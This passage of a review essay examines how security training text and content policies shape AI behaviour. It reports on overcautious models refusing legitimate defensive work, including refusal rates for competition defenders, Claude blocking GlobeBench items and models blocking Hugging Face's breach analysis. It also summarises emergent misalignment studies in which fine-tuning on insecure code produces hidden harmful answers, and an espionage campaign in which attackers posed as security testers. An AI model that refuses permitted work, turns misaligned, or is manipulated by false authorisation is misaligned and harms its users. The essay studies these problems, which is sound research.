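This remedy has a limit for developers who want to teach security. A model can write its own vulnerable search page because it already knows how. To teach an attack technique the model doesn't know, the developer needs textbooks, public exploits or answers from a stronger model, and these are the unfamiliar kind of text that caused conditional misalignment. Reinforcement learning on practice tasks might avoid this problem, because the model improves by generating its own attempts. But the experiments on false trivia and security code used fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues leave full reinforcement learning to later work.

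### Distance from the training data

The idea that a model infers a kind of assistant has a competitor. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data and that describing it as an evil personality is misleading. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied toxic text.)

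They measured how close a new prompt was to the fine-tuning data inside the original model, before any harmful training. For a prompt x, the distance is

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where h(x) is the model's internal activity on the prompt and μ is the average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The team then fine-tuned the model and had another model score how harmful its answers were.

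Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only about −0.07. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how precisely distance predicts harmfulness for a single prompt, because the team averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which smooths out chance variation, and reported the layer of each model with the best correlation. Many other layers showed the same pattern.

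Misalignment on the standard questions fell by 52.5% on average when the team presented the same harmful material as code instead of conversational advice. A collection of security questions and answers might therefore affect a model's ordinary conversation more than the same facts in a program would, though the team didn't test attack material.

The case against an evil personality is less convincing. Li and colleagues used system prompts to tell some models to be evil and compared them with models fine-tuned on insecure code. Distance predicted harmfulness well in the fine-tuned models, with an average correlation of −0.75, but hardly at all in the prompted ones, where the average was −0.08. However, the correlation varied widely between the prompted models. For Olmo-3.1-32B, it was nearly the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

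The two explanations may be compatible. A model could learn to act like a malicious assistant mainly in situations that resemble its training, which is close to how Dubiński and colleagues describe conditional misalignment. The inferred motive would then help determine whether the misbehaviour appears at all, and distance from the training data would predict where it appears.

The educational set is a good test of the distance explanation, but Li and colleagues' main experiments used the insecure set. General questions about money or gender roles are far from both kinds of coding request. Unless they are much farther from the teaching requests, distance alone would not easily explain why GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 57.7% of the time after training on the insecure set and 0.2% after training on the educational set. Distance more easily explains why a classroom setting makes the misbehaviour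 return, since that setting brings the question closer to the teaching requests.

Their results also make a general fix look less likely, because a correction developed on one dataset could worsen a model trained on another. Earlier researchers had found similar internal directions in models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice, which suggested that developers could remove misalignment by suppressing one direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, suppressing that model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but suppressing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased them to 15.28%.

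All of these percentages depend on imperfect AI judges. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human scores for 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. That is good enough to detect the difference between 57.7% and 0.2%, but differences of a point or two may not be meaningful.

### Why pretraining is a separate question

Every result on the educational set comes from fine-tuning a finished chat model on a few thousand examples, and Anthropic's result comes from reinforcement learning. Pretraining on security text differs from both because the model has no settled role as an assistant yet, and most of the documents don't consist of a request and an answer. A model might learn from the SQL chapter how textbooks discuss attacks without learning anything about how it should treat users.

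Security text would also be a small part of the corpus, which could weaken any effect on general behaviour. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that dilution can hide misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. At 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the format of Python code. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 31.2%. Some misalignment remained even at 5% insecure code.

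Later training on good examples helped more. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Afterwards, it gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions, and only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the questions used the coding format. A pretrained model normally goes through far more later training than this, which is mildly reassuring. But the training examples in these experiments showed an assistant supplying insecure code without warning, so the results don't measure how much misalignment remains after pretraining on text that openly explains its purpose.

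To test whether educational framing changes a model's wider behaviour, a developer could pretrain one model on plain security text and another on the same text with educational framing, then give both the same later training. Because the developer would know which framing the second model had seen, it could ask both models general questions with and without that framing. Somebody who had only the finished model would have to guess what to put in the prompt, and standard questions alone would not have revealed most of the misbehaviour in GPT-4.1.

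## How content policies sort security material, and what a claim of authorisation changes

Once a model is in use, users supply the framing, and the developer needs a policy on which requests the model should answer. Under some policies, the decision depends on the user's stated purpose, so the model would write a vulnerable search page for someone who says they are a teacher but not for someone who admits to planning a fraud. Under others, it depends on how much the content would help an attacker, whoever requested it. A developer sorting documents for a training corpus faces a similar choice, because the same attack code can appear with or without a label saying it is for teaching.

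### Judging a request by its content

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue for judging requests by their content. Most of them work or have worked at Irregular, the company that made CyScenarioBench. They describe two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to hold passwords, copy those files, and erase the logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

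Linder and colleagues consider stated intent unreliable because an attacker who learns that the introduction to a request matters will write a better one. They say that a user's real intent generally cannot be deduced from the request alone. They asked security experts to ignore stated intent and rate requests on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest category | Highest category |
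|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none | All or nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm | Negligible | Critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would show | Little or no security knowledge | Ten or more years of experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible | Protection against wide classes of attack |
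| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | Almost never | Routinely |

The offensive action contribution of a request can range from nothing to most of an attack. Checking a private program for syntax errors contributes nothing, and looking for common vulnerabilities in it contributes a little. Writing exploits for those vulnerabilities contributes meaningfully. If the user also wants the model to find other people's systems and run the exploits against them, the model would be carrying out most of the attack.

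To estimate how useful an answer is to an attacker, Linder and colleagues combine the harm an attack could do with how much the answer raises its chance of success. They describe this in words, but for a single attack it amounts to

offensive utility = increase in the chance of success × harm if it succeeds

Contribution and complexity together indicate the increase in likelihood. A simple answer adds little because the attacker could probably have managed without the model. One answer may support several attacks, and the framework lets a developer use either the average or the worst case, a choice that can change the decision. Suppose an answer makes a nuisance attack with a harm of 1 more likely by 50 percentage points, and a serious break-in with a harm of 100 more likely by 2 points. Multiplying each harm by its increase in likelihood gives 0.5 and 2. With a limit of 1.5, the developer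 would allow the answer if it used the average (1.25) and refuse it if it used the worst case (2).

Linder and colleagues count defensive benefit across all users, so they include how often a type of request is used for defence. They leave frequency out when measuring harm because they think a few capable attackers cause most of it. This makes the comparison uneven. If a type of request helps defenders 10,000 times and attackers 500 times, the framework records only how common it is among defenders. They suggest the frequency of malicious use as a possible extra dimension.

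They illustrate the framework with worked examples and did not test it on a large set of requests. One example compares two nearly identical requests for instructions on making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on network equipment. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue puts both under the same technique. The experts rated them equally on contribution and benefit, but rated the network equipment request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among honest users. A policy could therefore allow the Windows request and refuse the other.

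The team also wrote three example policies. The strictest allows a request only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would block a request for safer settings for a company's internet domain because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. The other two policies would allow that request. Only the most permissive policy would allow a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about certain addresses.

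Linder and colleagues claim that their approach resolves inconsistencies in how current models behave. Their examples show that it can give consistent reasons for a decision, but they didn't build an automatic classifier or train a model to follow any of the policies. Their experts also disagreed about some ratings and found frequency highly subjective.

Purpose is also hard to exclude completely. The experts judged the defensive benefit of the cloud-storage request to be limited "without additional context", which implies that context could raise it. An attacker can also split a job into small requests that each contribute little, and a policy that rates each request separately will miss their combined effect. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend that developers monitor requests cumulatively as well.

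### Four documents under both rules

The two rules often give the same result for training documents. The table applies the content-based framework to four kinds of document. Linder and colleagues rated only requests, so these ratings are illustrative.

| Document | Contribution to an attack | Risk | Complexity | Defensive benefit | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook chapter on SQL injection | Minimal | Low | Low | Significant | Very common |
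| Advisory about a flaw in one product | Minimal | Depends on the product | Moderate | Moderate | Very common |
| Write-up of a competition puzzle | Meaningful for the practice target | Low | Varies | Moderate | Occasional |
| Source code of working malware | Nearly complete | High | High | Moderate, mainly for analysts | Uncommon |

A purpose rule would keep the first three because their authors wrote them to teach or protect people. It would treat the malware inconsistently, removing the source code if it came from a criminal forum but keeping the same files if they came from a researcher's archive. A content rule would probably remove both copies. That makes more sense if the developer wants to limit the model's capabilities, because the model can learn the same techniques from either copy.

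The rules also conflict when an advisory has a working exploit attached. The advisory's purpose is still protective, but the exploit raises its contribution to an attack from minimal to meaningful. A competition write-up can change category in the same way if its technique also works on a widely used product.

Contribution, complexity and defensive benefit carry over from requests to documents fairly well. The WMDP instructions for rating offensive-security documents already look for enough procedural detail to carry out an operation, which is close to asking about contribution. Other parts of a request rule don't fit:

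- **One document rarely matters much by itself.** A model learns from thousands of documents about SQL injection, so removing a single chapter changes almost nothing. Splitting an attack across several requests is a trick that a request policy has to guard against, but in a corpus knowledge is normally spread out like this.
- **The author isn't the user.** A person who types a false purpose may be trying to get an exploit. A textbook author usually has no such motive, and a developer can check the publisher. But an honest label on the chapter says nothing about who will later use the model.
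- **Filtering applies to everybody.** A company can refuse a stranger and answer an approved tester a minute later, but removing the material from the corpus takes it away from both.

Stated purpose may still affect how a model behaves after training. In experiments by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, giving a legitimate reason for insecure code in the training requests greatly reduced the model's wider misbehaviour. A developer could therefore choose which documents to keep by their content and still care how those documents are framed.

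### When defenders mention permission

A purpose rule should help people who have permission to do security work, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found signs that mentioning permission can make a model less helpful. The Scale AI team used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had approved the whole exercise, so any refusal denied help to a legitimate defender.

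| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| With offensive terms, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without offensive terms | 11.2% |
| With an authorisation claim | 21.8% |
| Without an authorisation claim | 11.6% |
| Prompts with a claim, after rewording to remove it | 13.7% |

The models refused most often in some of the most urgent work, rejecting 43.8% of requests about strengthening a system's settings and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of authorisation claims. A justification may mark a request as sensitive, or the model may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often claim to be security researchers.

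Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024. The comparisons of prompts with and without certain words are observational. A student who mentions an exploit is probably asking for something different from one who doesn't, so the word itself may not have caused the refusal.

The percentages imply that only about 120 prompts had offensive terms and a similar number had an authorisation claim. Campbell and colleagues highlight a 50.0% refusal rate for prompts with both, but the percentages also suggest that there were only about ten of these, so the models refused about five.

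The team labelled the prompts automatically by searching for keywords. Phrases such as "our network" and "competition" counted as authorisation signals, although neither means that the owner has agreed to a test. Keyword rules also identified the refusals. When three people checked 200 responses, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the rules had flagged 50%. Given the reported agreement of 80%, the reviewers judged that about 35 of the 100 flagged responses weren't refusals.

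The rules counted phrases such as "could be used for" and "potentially malicious" as signs of refusal, but a helpful explanation of malware might easily include them. This could have exaggerated the effect of offensive terms. Campbell and colleagues call their refusal rates upper bounds and say the patterns remain valid. The claim about the patterns would be more convincing if they had shown that the rules made mistakes equally often in each group.

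The rewording test is the best evidence that the claims themselves mattered, because it kept the technical task largely the same. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, but in a group of about 120 that is only around ten fewer. Campbell and colleagues describe rewording "refused prompts". If they reran only those, some might have succeeded on a second attempt without rewording, and they report no test of unchanged prompts to rule this out. The rewording could also alter more than the claim. In the published example, a tool for training "cyber athletes" became a tool to "enhance our skills".

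The study gives good reason to doubt that mentioning permission helped these models recognise legitimate work, but weaker evidence that it made them more likely to refuse.

### Tests on newer models

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, from law. It tested small open models on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, with and without an introduction claiming that the user worked for a national supreme court. The table shows the results in French, for 1,000 prompts per model.

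| Model | Refused without the claim | Refused with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 0.2% |

Both columns use the same prompts, so differences between tasks can't explain the increase. In English, a claim to be a defence lawyer also raised refusals in every model except Qwen, but in German the claim had little effect on Apertus.

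Resemblance to a jailbreak may not fully explain these refusals. In English, Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite claim of authority than after an open instruction to ignore their restrictions. That comparison isn't conclusive, since the instruction may have worked in some cases. The experiment also didn't involve security work or any large commercial model.

In another study, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models attempted a penetration test 400 times under instructions that described the work as authorised. No refusal persisted after a single follow-up message about authorisation early in the run, but this result doesn't count any refusals that the message overcame. The models included older and smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini, and every run used the same framing, so the study can't show whether the models would have refused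 without it.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested eight models on 150 security requests, divided equally between benign, ambiguous and high-risk. A model that refused a request could comply fully with the same request when the earlier conversation appeared to show that it had already accepted something similar.

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, propose judging requests by the target as well. An agent would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power or transport systems, and always help with obvious practice targets. For anything in between, it would inspect the target and decide from context. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on practice pages and real websites to which they had added vulnerable pages.

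Refusals depended more on the web address a model saw than on the content at that address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused when a harmless practice page appeared under a real organisation's address, but never refused in the realistic test. In that test, GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, and six of the eight models refused no more than 5%. Jones and colleagues wanted models to inspect the target first and then refuse, but this happened in only 18 of 800 attempts. They also point out that an agent cannot reliably verify that a user has permission.

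Current models can still block a lot of legitimate work. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recounts that after a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, commercial models blocked the staff's analysis of material from the attack, so they ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on their own computers. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, four Claude models blocked between 41% and 80% of the items. Nearly all the blocks cited restrictions on cyber content. Neither case tested whether an authorisation claim would have helped.

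Believing such claims is also risky. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers presented their work to Claude as legitimate security testing.

### Why verification changes more than a claim

A claim is useful evidence only if legitimate users make it more often than attackers do. For any signal, whether a typed claim or a successful identity check,

odds that the user is legitimate = odds before × P(signal | legitimate) / P(signal | attacker)

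Suppose 95% of the people requesting help with an exploit are legitimate, which gives odds of 19 to 1. If 60% of them mention permission, but 90% of attackers do so because they have heard that it works, the odds for a user who mentions permission are about 13 to 1, so the claim is slight evidence against the user. Now suppose that 40% of legitimate users would apply for verified access and pass, compared with 1% of attackers. The odds for a user who passes are 760 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why passing a check that attackers find hard to pass is much stronger evidence of legitimacy than a claim anyone can copy.

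The last example also leaves 60% of legitimate users unverified. A developer has to decide how to treat them, and the formula doesn't justify treating every unverified user as an attacker.

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, the first model on which it tested automatic blocking of risky security requests ahead of a wider release of Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two categories of blocked use. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone, while high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, were available to approved users. The company therefore considered a user's identity only after the content of the request had placed it in the second category.

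Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a newer version with three tiers, which also gives approved users access to Mythos models.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | 75 |
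| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A company seeking Red Team Access for its own testers must show evidence of a security programme and of the testers' experience. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

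Approval brings continuing obligations. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. Participants must also use security measures such as multi-factor authentication, which make it harder for a thief to use an approved account. A typed claim of authorisation provides none of these safeguards, because the person who made it can repeat it in another conversation.

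Verification mostly establishes who the user is, so a dishonest employee at an approved firm could still attack a system outside the agreed limits. Data retention may help Anthropic discover this afterwards. For work on customers' systems, a security firm needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic requires the firm's own staff to review the results before the customer gets them.

Some legitimate users still won't get the access they need. An independent penetration tester with written permission from a client can apply as an individual only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds that Anthropic may reject organisations it can't identify and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Approved users may still have requests blocked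 by mistake.

A stated purpose can still count against a request. Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, and the Cyber Verification Program asks for evidence only when the stated purpose is legitimate. This is reasonable because attackers and honest testers both have a reason to say they have permission, but legitimate users have little reason to say they intend a crime. The experts who rated requests for Linder and colleagues ignored stated purpose altogether, and a policy that did the same would disregard useful evidence when someone openly admits malicious intent.

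### Rules for using models and rules for training them

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes authorisation central. It forbids users from finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission, bypassing security controls without authorisation, and creating or distributing malware. It exempts security research, testing and tool development on the user's own systems, on systems whose owner has agreed, or within an authorised bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic added a section on compromising computers and networks in a 2025 update, and the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

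OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, are much shorter on this subject. They prohibit the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity. They have no general exemption for penetration testing, but breaking into "another's system" with the owner's agreement is arguably neither malicious nor abusive. OpenAI can also approve exceptions for particular partners and uses.

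| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy list particular attack activities? | Yes, in some detail | Only in general terms |
| Does it expressly exempt authorised security testing? | Yes | No |
| How can users get wider access? | The Cyber Verification Program | Approved exceptions, and the Daybreak programme for security work |

Both policies depend on facts that may not appear in a request, such as who owns a system. Even when the model can't check those facts, the policies set out what users are allowed to do and give the company grounds to close an account if it later discovers that a claim was false. Neither policy covers whether the company itself may train on the SQL chapter or on malware source code.

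OpenAI's policy generally bars users from training competing models on its models' outputs. OpenAI says such training can transfer capabilities without the accompanying safeguards. The same concern could apply to a security dataset built from a strong model's exploit attempts, because a model trained on it might learn the skill without the original company's checks on who uses it.

GitHub's 2021 policy fits documents better. It allows dual-use security research, including exploits and malware, but forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. GitHub can also restrict a particular item if attackers are abusing it widely. The malware in a researcher's archive could therefore stay online until somebody used the site to help deliver it to victims. This works because GitHub can remove the file when circumstances change. A developer that has already trained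 a model on the file would have to use unlearning, add safeguards or retrain the model.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing the training corpus. It names cyber offence as a major risk that developers of the most advanced models should assess, and lists filtering training data among the possible safety measures. But its example of filtering concerns data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached an answer. The code doesn't specify whether a developer should remove exploits, keep them with educational framing, or confine them to a separate module.
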